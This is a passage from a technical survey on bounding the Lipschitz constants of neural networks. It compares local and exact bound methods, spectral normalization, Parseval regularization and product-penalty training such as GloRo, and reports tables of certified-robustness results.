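Known slopes also limit each entry of the Jacobian. The calculation starts from the last weight matrix and works back to the input, multiplying by the slopes of each activation layer and then by the next weight matrix. If an entry lies between 2 and 5 before it is multiplied by a neuron's slope, it keeps that range if the neuron is on, becomes 0 if the neuron is off, and lies between 0 and 5 if the neuron is undecided. The result is a range for every derivative. Adding up the largest possible absolute values in each row and taking the largest sum gives an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant in the max norm.

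The FastLip method works this way. RecurJac, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018, refines it with a recursive calculation. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*, go further by bounding each quantity between two linear functions of earlier quantities instead of two fixed numbers.

Linear functions preserve some of the cancellation that ranges lose. Suppose an undecided slope s contributes to a derivative along two paths, with weights 1 and −1. The two contributions cancel. With ranges, the first lies between 0 and 1 and the second between −1 and 0, so their sum could be anything from −1 to 1. A linear formula keeps s as a variable, so it gives s − s = 0. If s multiplies another uncertain entry z between −1 and 1, the product sz lies between (z − 1)/2 and (z + 1)/2, so the bounds keep part of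 the dependence on z. Shi and colleagues show that RecurJac is a special case of their method, one that uses ranges in the harder cases.

Branch and bound can tighten the result further by splitting an undecided neuron into two cases, bounding each separately and keeping the larger bound. For ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) on the region from −1 to 1, both neurons are undecided and the product of the layer norms is 2. Only the first neuron is on when x is positive, and only the second when x is negative, so one split gives a bound of 1 in each case, which is exact. But with n undecided neurons there can be up to 2ⁿ cases.

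On tiny networks, Shi and colleagues got bounds comparable to the exact values. Their method also runs on convolutional networks too large for earlier local methods.

### Exact computation

Jordan and Dimakis compute the local constant exactly with LipMIP. The method assigns a binary variable to each ReLU that could be either on or off in the region, and describes the network's output and Jacobian with linear inequalities. A standard mixed-integer solver then finds the largest Jacobian norm in the region. This works for the max norm, which linear inequalities can describe, but not for the Euclidean norm.

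They used LipMIP to measure the errors of other methods in the max norm. One set of networks had three hidden layers of 20 neurons and distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s. For these networks, the region let every pixel change by up to 0.1. The other set had ten inputs and 70 hidden neurons, and the region was the whole unit cube from which the training data came.

| Method | Time, digits | Error, digits | Error, whole cube |
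|---|---|---|---|
| Largest slope at 1,000 random points | 0.33 s | −42% | −33% |
| LipMIP | 69 s | 0 | 0 |
| LipMIP without the 0-or-1 requirement | 0.23 s | +39% | +362% |
| FastLip | 0.002 s | +63% | +388% |
| LipSDP (global) | 21 s | +114% | +39% |
| Product (global) | Under 0.001 s | +213% | +997% |

The two fast local methods were more accurate than LipSDP in the small region but much less accurate on the whole cube, where fewer neurons stay fixed. Part of this reversal comes from the choice of norm. LipSDP and the layer-by-layer product both bound the Euclidean constant, and converting their bounds to the max norm multiplies them by the square root of the number of inputs, a factor of 28 for the digits and 3.2 for the cube. The LipSDP figures also come from LipSDP-Network, which does not give a valid bound in general.

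For the digits, the largest value that random sampling found was only 58% of the true maximum, although the region was small. An empirical lower bound can therefore be well below the true constant even when no unusual inputs are involved.

Exact values also show how training affects the true constant. On a network with two inputs, the constant grew during training. It was larger with a penalty on the squared weights than without one, and it stayed lowest with training on adversarial examples. In another experiment, widening the network raised the true constant only slightly, but the errors of the fast estimates kept growing.

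LipMIP's running time depends heavily on the network and the region. It averaged 69 seconds on the digits, with a standard deviation of 70. On random networks with only 32 hidden neurons, it averaged 363 seconds over a whole cube, and stopping once the answer was provably within 10% saved just 7 seconds. Shi and colleagues put the practical limit at tens of neurons and say that LipBaB, an exact branch-and-bound method, also fails to scale.

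Jordan and Dimakis showed that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can approximate the local Lipschitz constant of every network to within a factor that grows almost in proportion to the network's size. Their proof relates the problem to finding a graph's largest set of points in which no two are connected, which is just as hard to approximate.

### Semidefinite bounds in a shrinking region

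*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* adapts the layer-by-layer calculation of ECLipsE, in which a matrix M_{k−1} describes the possible changes after layer k − 1. The square root of the i-th diagonal entry of W_k M_{k−1}⁻¹ W_kᵀ bounds how sensitive neuron i's input is to the network's input. Multiplying this bound by the region's radius limits how far the neuron's input can move from its value at the region's centre, which narrows the interval of possible slopes. For example, a tanh neuron whose input lies between 2 and 3 has a slope between 0.01 and 0.07 instead of between 0 and 1. The method uses the narrower intervals to compute M_k, then repeats these steps for the next layer.

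The table shows the bounds from its most accurate version for three random networks with five inputs and 128 neurons per layer. The networks use leaky ReLU activations with slope 0.01 for negative inputs.

| Radius of region | 5 layers | 30 layers | 60 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product (all inputs) | 67 | 3 × 10¹⁰ | 4 × 10²¹ |
| 5 | 12.2 | 1.8 × 10⁶ | 1.7 × 10¹⁴ |
| 1 | 9.2 | 9.4 × 10⁵ | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ |
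| 0.2 | 1.6 | 8.5 × 10⁴ | 9.3 × 10¹¹ |
| 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.0090 | 0.000029 |
| 0.008 | 0.30 | 0.0021 | 0.000011 |
| 0.00032 | 0.235 | 0.0015 | 0.0000063 |
| Jacobian norm at the centre | 0.235 | 0.0015 | 0.0000063 |

In the smallest region, each bound equals the Jacobian norm at the centre to the precision shown. The true local constant cannot be below that norm, so the bound is exact to that precision. For the 60-layer network, the bound falls by 16 orders of magnitude when the radius shrinks from 0.2 to 0.04. This is probably because narrower ranges in one layer fix more neurons, which tightens the bound for the next layer and narrows its ranges in turn.

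The same all-or-nothing pattern appears in 20 larger random networks with 30 to 70 layers, all bounded within radius 1. The bound was below 0.01 for twelve of them and between 55 and about 37,000 for the other eight. For five of those eight, LipSDP gave a smaller bound without using the region, even though it had to analyse ten layers at a time and multiply the results.

*Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs* (Ebihara, Dai and colleagues, 2023) uses semidefinite programs to bound the local Lipschitz constant and can also test whether the bound is exact. The method adds inequalities that capture the behaviour of ReLU more accurately. The programs become intractable for networks with hundreds of ReLUs, so the method first constructs a smaller network that computes the same function near the chosen input.

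### How large should the region be?

A local bound holds only for perturbations that stay inside the region. If B(r) is the bound for radius r and m is the gap between the top two scores, the certified radius is therefore the smaller of r and m/(√2 · B(r)). Shrinking the region tightens the bound but also lowers r, which caps the certified radius.

*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* reports certificates for an MNIST network with three hidden layers of 128 neurons, trained with a penalty on its Jacobian. The product for this network is 236. The results for one test image with a gap of about 0.97 were as follows.

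| Region radius r | B(r) | m/(√2 · B(r)) | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 60.0 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| 1/32 | 47.5 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| 1/64 | 34.9 | 0.020 | 0.016 |
| 1/128 | 14.3 | 0.048 | 0.008 |
| 1/256 | 6.1 | 0.113 | 0.004 |

The bound at radius 1/256 is 39 times smaller than the product, but the best certified radius is only about five times larger than the product's 0.0029. Choosing the best region for each of 20 images gave an average certified radius of 0.0122, 6.1 times the product's.

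The region accounts for less than half of that gain. At radius 1/2, the bound was already 3.9 times smaller than the product. The region was probably too large to help at that radius, because the bound was the same to seven digits for all 20 images. Shrinking the region increased the average certified radius by another factor of only about 1.6. The largest gain was a factor of 8, for an image whose gap was so small that even the smallest region was large enough.

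These certified radii are still small. A standard attack with perturbations of length 1/2, about 40 times the average certified radius, fooled the network on only 4.25% of test images. The attack may have missed some adversarial examples, so the network's true robustness lies between what the certificates guarantee and what the attack suggests.

Repeating the calculation for every image can also take a long time, whereas the product of the layers' bounds has to be computed only once. For a random network with 70 layers of 120 neurons, the most accurate version of the method took 24 minutes on a laptop for a single region. At that rate, 10,000 test images would take more than five months. A version that uses formulas instead of semidefinite programs took 3.4 seconds per region, or about nine and a half hours for 10,000 images, but its bound was about 6,000 times larger.

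### Training with a local bound

Semidefinite and mixed-integer solvers are too slow to run at every training step, so Huang and colleagues use the simpler bound described at the start. They delete the rows and columns of neurons with constant output, then multiply the norms of the reduced weight matrices. They set the region's radius to the perturbation size ε they want to certify, so the cap doesn't exclude any perturbation they need to cover. For each training image, they add √2 · ε times the local bound to the score of every wrong class and train the network to still score the correct class highest.

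A ReLU whose input stays positive does not help this bound, because its output still varies. They therefore clip each ReLU at a learned upper limit θ, so that its output is constant whenever its input stays below 0 or stays above θ. They also clip MaxMin, limiting the larger value of each pair from above and the smaller from below. An extra loss term rewards constant outputs.

With these changes, Huang and colleagues could delete more than 45% of the rows and columns. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of length up to 36/255, they certified 54.3% of test images with clipped ReLU and 60.7% with clipped MaxMin. They achieved higher accuracy, both certified and on unperturbed images, than the earlier Lipschitz-based methods they compared against. The bound still multiplies the norms of the reduced matrices, so any misalignment among the remaining neurons loosens it.

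## Do spectral normalization, weight rescaling and Parseval regularization make the bound tight?

One can limit the norm of every layer during training, rather than compute a better bound afterward, to keep the product of the norms small. But a small bound is not necessarily tight. If a method lowers the true Lipschitz constant and the product by the same factor, the looseness factor does not change. Some implementations also fail to limit the norm as intended, so the bound computed from the intended limits is not valid.

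### Four update rules

*Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning* (Yoshida and Miyato, 2017) adds a penalty to the training loss equal to α/2 times the sum of the squared spectral norms of the layers. For a weight matrix W with largest singular value σ, the penalty's gradient is ασuvᵀ, where v is the input direction that W stretches most and u is the direction of Wv. In a training step with learning rate η, the penalty therefore multiplies σ by 1 − ηα and leaves the other singular values unchanged.

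Spectral normalization sets the norm of each weight matrix to 1 instead of penalizing it. In *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks*, Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues (2018) replace W with W/‖W‖ every time the network runs. They designed the method for generative adversarial networks (GANs). In a GAN, one network generates images and a second, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. Training is more stable when the discriminator is not too steep.

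As mentioned earlier, Gouk and colleagues scale down only the layers whose norm exceeds a limit λ. Their rule replaces W with

W / max(1, ‖W‖/λ).

Weight rescaling leaves a matrix within the limit unchanged, whereas spectral normalization also enlarges a matrix whose norm is below 1. The paper on weight rescaling describes the result as the closest matrix that respects the limit. This is true if distance is measured by the spectral norm, but clipping the singular values at the limit gives a matrix that is equally close. With a limit of 1, rescaling turns the singular values 3, 1 and 0.2 into 1, 0.33 and 0.07, while clipping turns them into 1, 1 and 0.2.

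Parseval regularization tries to make all the singular values equal to 1. Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, follow each training step with

W ← (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW.

This step keeps the singular directions and changes each singular value s to s + βs(1 − s²). Values between 0 and 1 rise, values slightly above 1 fall, and a value of exactly 0 stays at 0. If β is too large, the step overshoots. With β = 0.5, a value of 3 goes to −9 and then to 351. β has to be below 1/8 to bring 3 to 1 without changing its sign.

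The table shows what each rule does to a matrix with singular values 3, 1 and 0.2. The penalty uses α = 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.1, both from Yoshida and Miyato's experiments.

| Rule | After one step | After many steps with no other gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 2.997, 1, 0.2 | All shrink towards 0, the largest first |
| Spectral normalization | 1, 0.33, 0.07 | No further change |
| Rescaling with a limit of 2 | 2, 0.67, 0.13 | No further change |
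| Parseval step with β = 0.1 | 0.6, 1, 0.22 | All approach 1 |

### Norms that exceed the limit

The penalty sets no limit on the norm. Even with no opposing gradient, it would need about 1,100 steps to bring the norm from 3 down to 1. In real training, the norm settles where the gradients of the penalty and the loss balance. Gouk and colleagues add that the penalty acts on the sum of the squared norms, while the bound depends on their product. One can still compute a valid product after training, but its size is not known in advance.

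Spectral normalization is only as accurate as its estimate of ‖W‖. Miyato and colleagues run one round of power iteration per training step, starting from the previous step's vector. Since power iteration never overestimates the norm, dividing W by the estimate leaves a norm of 1 or slightly more. They measured the norms of seven convolutional layers while training a discriminator on CIFAR-10. Most stayed within 0.05 of 1, but the sixth and seventh were off by more than 0.1 early in training. If all seven norms were 1.05, their product would be 1.41, so the error is small, and running more rounds after training removes it.

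The Parseval step is slow at the values of β that people use. Cisse and colleagues chose 0.0003 for the CIFAR datasets. With no other gradient, a singular value of 3 then takes about 3,800 steps to fall to 1.05, and one of 0.2 takes about 9,000 steps to reach 0.95. Their training runs had roughly 78,000 steps, which is long enough, but the gradient of the loss also changes the singular values. If it raises one by 0.0001 per step, the value settles near 1.14, and the product over 28 layers at that value is more than 30.

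Evidence on how well this works in practice is mixed. In a fully connected network trained on CIFAR-10, Cisse and colleagues found singular values tightly concentrated around 1. *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018) reports that the weights' singular values could be far from 1 in MNIST experiments, especially when training was stopped early to get the best accuracy. Cisse and colleagues also apply ordinary weight decay to the last layer, so their method doesn't fix the Lipschitz constant of the whole network even when the hidden layers' singular values all equal 1.

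### The wrong norm for convolutions

Convolutions cause a much larger error. A kernel with *a* input channels, *b* output channels and a 3 × 3 window has 9*ab* weights. Yoshida and Miyato arrange them in a matrix with *b* rows and 9*a* columns and penalize its norm. Miyato and colleagues divide the weights by the same norm. But this matrix only describes how one patch of the image determines the output at one position, while the convolution applies it to overlapping patches at every position.

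The reshaped matrix's norm is at most the convolution's true norm, provided a whole patch fits inside the image. Suppose an input is zero outside one patch and, inside it, equals the direction the matrix stretches most. The output at that position alone is then as long as the input times the matrix's norm.

The true norm can be larger because each input value appears in several patches. For a one-dimensional convolution of width 2k + 1, Cisse and colleagues show that it is at most √(2k + 1) times the norm of the reshaped matrix. The same argument gives a factor of 3 for a 3 × 3 window that moves one pixel at a time. Two kernels of width 3 show how much the ratio can vary:

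(1, 1, 1)/√3 and (0, 1, 0).

Both kernels have a reshaped norm of 1. The first multiplies a long constant signal by √3, except at the ends, so its true norm is close to √3. The second copies its input, so its true norm is 1. The ratio between the two norms therefore depends on the weights, although Miyato and colleagues remark that the norms differ only by a predefined constant.

The convolutional discriminator they used for CIFAR-10 has four layers with 3 × 3 windows, each with a factor of 3, and three layers with 4 × 4 windows that move two pixels at a time, each with a factor of 2. Even if every reshaped norm is exactly 1, the whole network's Lipschitz constant is only guaranteed to be at most 3⁴ · 2³ = 648, not 1.

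Cisse and colleagues make the bound valid by dividing each convolution's output by √(2k + 1). This correction is based on the worst-case kernel, so it can be far too strict for others. In two dimensions, it would divide the output of a 3 × 3 kernel by 3, even if the kernel only copies the image. Twenty such copying layers would shrink every change to the input by a factor of about 3.5 billion, while the bound would still be 1.

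### Better norms for convolutions

Gouk and colleagues run power iteration on the convolution itself, replacing multiplication by W with a convolution and multiplication by Wᵀ with a transposed convolution. This accounts for stride and zero padding, and it needs a forward and a backward pass for only one vector rather than a whole batch.

Fourier analysis gives the exact norm when a convolution wraps around at the edges. With one channel, the convolution multiplies each frequency in the signal by a number, and the norm is the largest absolute value of these numbers. For (1, 1, 1)/√3, the number at frequency ω is (1 + 2 cos ω)/√3, which is largest at ω = 0, where it equals √3. With several channels, each frequency has a small matrix instead of a number, and the norm is the largest singular value among all these matrices. According to *Depthwise Separable Convolutions Allow for Fast and Memory-Efficient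 Spectral Normalization* (Runkel, Etmann and colleagues, 2021), computing all these singular values is quite slow, and the result is only approximate for the more common convolutions that pad with zeros.

Runkel and colleagues avoid both problems for depthwise separable convolutions, which first filter each channel separately and then mix the channels at each pixel. For the filtering step, they pad the kernel to the size of the padded image before taking its Fourier transform. The resulting upper bound is valid with zero padding and, they report, quite tight in practice. Training the image classifier MobileNetV2 on ImageNet with their method took only 2% longer per epoch.

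The product of the layer norms can be a loose bound even when each norm is exact. *Compact Circulant Layers with Spectral Priors* (2026) obtains exact layer norms from the same Fourier structure but multiplies them in the usual way, so its bound still doesn't account for misalignment between layers.

Normalizing by the wrong norm can work better in training. Lin, Sekar and Fanti (2020), in *Why Spectral Normalization Stabilizes GANs*, note that stricter versions of spectral normalization, including Gouk and colleagues', perform poorly in GANs without tuning, while Miyato and colleagues' version needs none. They attribute this to the similarity between Miyato and colleagues' version and a standard initialization that keeps gradients from vanishing.

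A calculation with random weights supports their explanation. For a large random 3 × 3 kernel with equally many input and output channels, the true norm is about 1.5 times the reshaped norm. A typical change keeps ¾ of its length when the kernel is divided by the reshaped norm and half when it is divided by the true norm. Over seven layers without activations, the change keeps 13% of its length in the first case and 0.8% in the second, so correctly limiting each layer's norm to 1 can leave very little signal.

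### Dividing by the norm keeps the looseness

Dividing each weight matrix in a trained ReLU network by its norm, and rescaling the biases to match, divides the output by the product of the norms. The product bound falls to 1 and the true Lipschitz constant falls by the same factor, so the looseness factor does not change. For the random network with twenty square layers discussed earlier, normalization would reduce the product from about a billion to 1, but it would also make the function about a billion times flatter.

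Spectral normalization can leave the bound loose, as two layers with weights diag(3, 1) and diag(1, 3) show. Normalization turns the weights into diag(1, ⅓) and diag(⅓, 1), and the pair then shrinks every change to a third of its length. A network of ten such pairs has a bound of 1 but a true Lipschitz constant of 1/59,049. Parseval regularization would instead move both matrices towards the identity, for which the bound is exact.

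Any gain from spectral normalization must therefore come from training under the limit. When larger differences between scores improve the objective, training favors using as much of the permitted slope as possible. Miyato and colleagues show that the gradient through the division by the spectral norm contains an extra term along the top singular direction. When a larger output would improve the objective, this term lowers the top singular value relative to the others. For example, if singular values of 3, 1 and 0.2 become 2, 1 and 0.2, the normalized values change from 1, 0.33 and 0.07 to 1, 0.5 and 0.1.

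This pressure is apparently too weak to bring all the singular values to 1. Anil and colleagues report that spectral normalization allows this, but that it rarely happens in practice.

### What ReLU still loses

ReLU can make the bound loose even when every singular value is 1. Reducing the weights in the earlier dead-neuron example to 1 and −1 gives ReLU(−ReLU(x)), which always outputs 0. Its Lipschitz constant is therefore 0, but the bound is 1.

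Anil and colleagues studied networks with one output whose layers have spectral norm at most 1 and whose activations act on each coordinate separately, never decrease and have slope at most 1. They proved that such a network is linear if its gradient has length 1 almost everywhere. A nonlinear ReLU network of this kind must therefore have a gradient shorter than 1 on a set of inputs with positive measure. The layer-by-layer bound of 1 can still be exact, because the Lipschitz constant depends only on where the network is steepest. For example, ReLU(x) has slope 0 for all negative inputs, but its Lipschitz constant is 1, which equals its bound.

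But the limit restricts what a network can learn. Gouk and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers on points from sin(x) + cos(19x)/5, for x between −5 and 5. With a limit of 1 on every layer, the networks failed to follow even the slow sine wave, whose Lipschitz constant is only 1. Gouk and colleagues suspected that the optimization was at fault. But for the version that limits max norms, a result from Huster and colleagues shows that the networks cannot represent the sine. Its intrinsic variability on this interval, their measure of how much a function bends, is about 7.1, so a ReLU network needs a product of layer norms of at least 3.6 to represent it, while the limit keeps that product to at most 1.

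### True constants against certified ones

Anil and colleagues measured the bound's tightness most directly, by training small MNIST classifiers with a certified Lipschitz constant of 10. They kept the singular values of every layer almost exactly 1 with Björck orthonormalization, which repeats the Parseval step with β = ½ inside the network's forward pass, on weights scaled so that it converges. Fixed multipliers then raised the constant to 10. With ReLU, the largest Jacobian norm on the training data was about 8, so the bound was at most 1.25 times too large, and the Jacobian's singular values were spread between 4 and 8. With GroupSort, an activation that sorts its inputs in groups, the largest norm was close to 10, and nearly all the singular values lay between 9 and 10.

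The ReLU networks came this close to the limit partly by becoming more linear. In an ordinary network, almost no neuron was on for more than 40% of the training images. Under a strict limit, many more neurons were on most of the time, and in the worst case about 10% were on for every image, so they acted linearly on this data. If half the neurons were instead off in each of fifty orthogonal layers, ReLU would shrink a typical change by a factor of √2 per layer, or about 34 million overall.

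In another experiment, Anil and colleagues trained networks to be as steep as possible by maximizing the difference between the output at the centre of a sphere of radius 1 and the average output on its surface. A 1-Lipschitz function can reach a difference of at most 1. With 128 inputs and layers limited to norm 1, a three-layer ReLU network reached 0.51 and a seven-layer one 0.60. Each network's Lipschitz constant must be at least as large as the difference it reached, so the layer-by-layer bound of 1 was at most about 2 times too large for the three-layer network and 1.7 times too large for the seven-layer one.

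Anil and colleagues compared spectral normalization with orthonormal weights by training three-layer networks to separate real images from generated ones. The figures below are the differences between each network's average outputs for the two sets. Every network had a nominal bound of 1, so a larger difference means the network made better use of the permitted slope.

| Weights | Activation | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
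|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalization | ReLU | 0.95 | 1.12 |
| Orthonormal | ReLU | 1.40 | 1.39 |
| Spectral normalization | MaxMin | 1.36 | 1.62 |
| Orthonormal | MaxMin | 2.16 | 2.08 |

Raising the small singular values to 1 increased the difference by 24% to 59%, and replacing ReLU with MaxMin increased it by 43% to 54%. Both sources of loss therefore matter even in a three-layer network. These percentages do not measure the looseness factors, because a network can be very steep in a few places and still separate the two sets of images poorly.

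Measurements of the other methods mostly concern single layers or resistance to attacks. On CIFAR-100, Cisse and colleagues' Parseval network classified 55.4% of images correctly under a moderate-strength attack, compared with 44.6% for an ordinary network. The attack took a single gradient step, so stronger ones might have reduced accuracy further, and neither figure measures how close the product was to the true constant. The looseness factors in Newhouse and colleagues' 2025 comparison of weight constraints are also unknown.

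## Does penalizing the product bound in training make it tight?

Penalizing the product of the layer norms in training largely makes the bound tight on small networks. For networks trained this way on handwritten digits, the product can end up within 10% to 20% of an empirical lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. On harder images, it can end up within about a factor of two. Many different weights give nearly the same function but have very different products, so training can tighten the bound by moving to weights with a smaller product, often without fitting the data any worse.

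### How a penalty removes the excess

The product equals the true Lipschitz constant times the looseness factor, so a penalty on the product can lower either one. Lowering the true constant makes the function flatter, which usually makes it fit the data worse. The looseness factor can fall without changing the function, and so without increasing the rest of the loss.

Suppose two linear layers must together compute the identity and start as the misaligned pair diag(2, ½) and diag(½, 2), whose largest singular values multiply to 4. The penalty acts only on these values, so it lowers both 2s. The network then shrinks its input slightly, and the data term of the loss corrects this mainly by raising the ½s. This continues until both matrices are close to the identity and the product bound is close to 1.

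Kuang and colleagues prove a general version in their Theorem 2.5. If square matrices satisfy W_L ⋯ W₁ = I and there are no activations, the product of their norms is at least 1, because the identity has norm 1, and it equals 1 if every matrix is the identity. By the theorem, the product reaches this minimum exactly when every matrix has condition number 1, meaning that its largest and smallest singular values are equal.

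To see why, suppose the product of the norms is 1. The layers before the last multiply to the inverse of W_L, so the product of their norms is at least ‖W_L⁻¹‖. Therefore

1 ≥ ‖W_L‖ · ‖W_L⁻¹‖.

The right-hand side is the condition number of W_L, which is never below 1, so it must be 1. The product is still the identity after W_L moves to the other end of the chain, so the same argument covers every other layer. Conversely, if every layer has condition number 1, each layer stretches all vectors by a single factor. The whole network preserves length, so these factors multiply to 1.

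Kuang and colleagues treat the identity as representative of all invertible linear maps. The smallest product is exact for any linear map A, because one layer can be A and the others the identity, but the layers' condition numbers need not be 1. For A = diag(2, 1), this factorization gives an exact product of 2, and the layer A has condition number 2.

With ReLU, the product bound can be loose even at its minimum. For any network with one hidden layer that computes |x|, the product is at least 2, so no penalty can bring it down to the true Lipschitz constant of 1. Minimizing the penalized loss does remove other kinds of looseness. For example, ReLU(−1000 · ReLU(1000x)) outputs 0 whatever the sizes of its two weights, so the penalty can shrink them without changing the function. Rescaling neurons also leaves a ReLU network's function unchanged, so a network that minimizes the penalized loss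 already has the scaling that gives the smallest product.

### Putting the certificate into the loss

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, introduced a training method called GloRo, which uses the product to decide whether the network may answer. Let j be the class with the highest score, let yᵢ be the score of class i, and let Bᵢⱼ be an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the difference between scores i and j. GloRo adds one more class, meaning "not certified", with the score

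max over i ≠ j of (yᵢ + ε · Bᵢⱼ).

If the extra class's score is below the top score, no perturbation of length up to ε can change the network's answer. Suppose the top two scores are 5 and 3, and ε is 0.1. With a bound of 30, the extra class scores 3 + 0.1 × 30 = 6, which is above 5, so the answer is not certified. With a bound of 15, it scores 4.5, and the answer is certified.

The extra class is never the correct label, so an ordinary classification loss penalizes a large bound wherever it prevents certification or comes close to doing so. Leino and colleagues got better results from a variant that sums two terms, one for accuracy and one for how much the extra class changes the network's predicted probabilities. They estimate the layer norms with a few rounds of power iteration during training, then run it to convergence before certifying.

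Leino and colleagues prove that, in principle, using a single global bound need not reduce what can be certified, even though the bound has to cover the steepest place anywhere. Suppose a two-class network's local constants certify some finite set of images at radius ε. Any two of these images with different answers must be more than 2ε apart, because otherwise their midpoint would have two certified answers. Now assign every input to the class of its nearest image in the set, and score it by its distance to the boundary between the classes, divided by ε, with a minus sign for one class. This function has a global constant of at most 1/ε, and every image in the set lies more than ε from the boundary, so the global constant certifies them all. The proof doesn't show that training can find such a function, or that a network computing it would have a tight product.

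To measure tightness, they searched for the steepest slope of the difference between two class scores. They started from 100 random pairs of test images and moved both images in each pair with 7,500 gradient steps. Tiny ImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Dataset | Training | Product bound | Empirical lower bound | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Standard | 54,000 | 140 | 390 |
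| MNIST | GloRo, ReLU | 3.2 | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| MNIST | GloRo, MaxMin | 2.3 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | GloRo, MaxMin | 15.8 | 11.0 | 1.4 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Standard | 22 million | 360 | 61,000 |
| Tiny ImageNet | GloRo, ReLU | 7.7 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| Tiny ImageNet | GloRo, MaxMin | 12.5 | 5.9 | 2.1 |

On Tiny ImageNet, the MaxMin network's product bound is 1.8 million times smaller than the standard network's, while its lower bound is only 61 times smaller. If the lower bounds are accurate, the MaxMin network's function is 61 times flatter and its product bound is about 29,000 times tighter.

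The flatter functions are less accurate. GloRo lowered accuracy on unperturbed images from 99.0% to 97.0% on MNIST and from 85.7% to 77.0% on CIFAR-10, but only from 35.9% to 35.5% on Tiny ImageNet. It certified 62.8% of MNIST images at radius 1.58, and 58.4% of CIFAR-10 images and 22.4% of Tiny ImageNet images at radius 0.14, while the product bound certified none for the standard networks.

The ratio grows as the images get harder. But Leino and colleagues point out that searching for the steepest slope also gets harder with more inputs, so some of the gap may come from lower bounds that are too low. They also suggest that they used too few rounds of power iteration on the larger datasets. Their listed settings support this for the ReLU networks, but the MaxMin networks all used five rounds per step, regardless of dataset.

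Even a perfect estimate of the global constant would gain little here. The true constant is at least 11.0, and using 11.0 in place of the product would raise certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 58% to about 64%.

### A direct penalty

GloRo's loss mixes the product with the certificates of individual images. In the first version of their paper, from March 2026, Kuang and colleagues simply added 0.01 times the product to the usual classification loss. They trained networks on MNIST with two hidden layers of 128 neurons and an activation that computes both the sine and the cosine of each neuron's input. They also tried three other penalties. The two that appear below are a penalty on the sum of all squared weights and Yoshida and Miyato's penalty on the squared spectral norms.

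| Penalty | Product bound | Empirical lower bound | Ratio | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 187.3 | 59.0 | 3.2 | 1.70% |
| Squared weights | 36.0 | 18.1 | 2.0 | 1.58% |
| Squared spectral norms | 11.2 | 9.2 | 1.2 | 1.49% |
| Product | 5.69 | 5.18 | 1.1 | 1.41% |

Penalizing the product bound made it almost exact and slightly reduced the test error. But this shallow network's bound was only about three times too large before. The product bound fell 33-fold and the lower bound 11-fold, so most of the reduction came from the function becoming flatter.

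Within each layer, the singular values moved towards the largest one, as Theorem 2.5 would suggest. Penalizing the squared weights shrinks all the singular values by the same fraction, so it doesn't change their ratios. The penalty on squared spectral norms acts only on the largest singular value, but it had a smaller effect, which Kuang and colleagues attribute to the choice of penalty strength.

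The activation matters less for tightness. With the product penalty, the ratio was 1.08 for a ReLU network, 1.10 for sine and cosine, and 1.02 for absolute value. But the ReLU network was steeper and certified only 54% of test images at radius ½, compared with 69% for sine and cosine. GloRo's results follow the same pattern on MNIST, where the ReLU network's bound was at least as tight but its certified accuracy was about 11 percentage points lower. The penalty tightens the bound with either activation, but the choice of activation affects how well the network can fit the data under a small bound.

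The choice of norm matters more. For absolute-value networks, Kuang and colleagues found that the penalty lowered the ratio from 83 to 3.4 in the max norm, and from 65 to 2.2 in the norm that sums the coordinates' absolute values.

A tight global bound can still give conservative certificates. For the network trained with the product penalty and the sine and cosine activation, the certificates covered 68% of test images at radius ½, but an attack of that size left 95% correctly classified. Removing the remaining 10% of looseness would enlarge each certified radius by only 10%. The rest of the gap must come from the attack missing some adversarial examples or from the network being flatter near most images than at its steepest point.

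### The sine and cosine activation

A later version of the paper develops this activation further, replacing each number x with the pair (cos x, sin x), whose derivatives are −sin x and cos x. The squares of these derivatives add up to 1 for every x, so the activation preserves the length of every small change in its input. No neuron can be dead, because at least one of the two outputs always responds to a change in x.

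It also removes the need for biases inside the network. For any bias b,

sin(x + b) = sin b · cos x + cos b · sin x,

so a weighted pair of cosine and sine can represent any shift. This makes some cancellations visible in the weights. In the earlier example where biases make sine neurons cancel, a single pair can replace all the neurons. Both of its outgoing weights are then 0, and so is the product.

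The later version also gives each neuron a learned scale s, so the pair becomes s · cos(x/s) and s · sin(x/s). A larger scale makes the waves wider and taller without changing their steepest slope. The network can learn the right wavelength for each neuron without needing larger weights, and the scales don't appear in the product bound.

The activation alone does not make the bound tight. Two neurons with the same incoming weight can compute sin(x) − sin(x), which has a Lipschitz constant of 0, but the product bound is 2. Without the penalty, the MNIST network's product bound was more than three times the lower bound on its Lipschitz constant.

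Kuang and colleagues now choose a target for the bound and adjust the penalty's strength during training, instead of fixing it. Every 200 training steps, they multiply the strength by the current product divided by the target, so a product 50% above the target makes the penalty 50% stronger. Training can still end above the target, and one of their ten sine and cosine classifiers finished 0.2% above it.

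They trained ReLU networks in the same way to measure the effect of the activation. On MNIST, for targets between 10 and 100, the sine and cosine networks had 1.8 to 12 times lower training loss than the ReLU networks. They also had about 12% more weights, because each sine and cosine pair needs two outgoing weights where a ReLU needs one. Test accuracy differed little, ranging from 98.05% to 98.79% across all methods and targets. The networks were also compared with several kinds of constrained layers, but only by how well each fits the data under a given bound, so these experiments don't measure looseness.

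### Choosing the bound, and deeper networks

All these methods require someone to choose how small the product should be, by setting a penalty strength, a radius or a target. *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) uses the network's confidence to make this choice. A classifier is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. A standard way to improve calibration is to divide all the scores by a number T, the temperature, chosen on held-out images. Doing this after training only rescales the scores, so it doesn't change the looseness factor or any certified radius.

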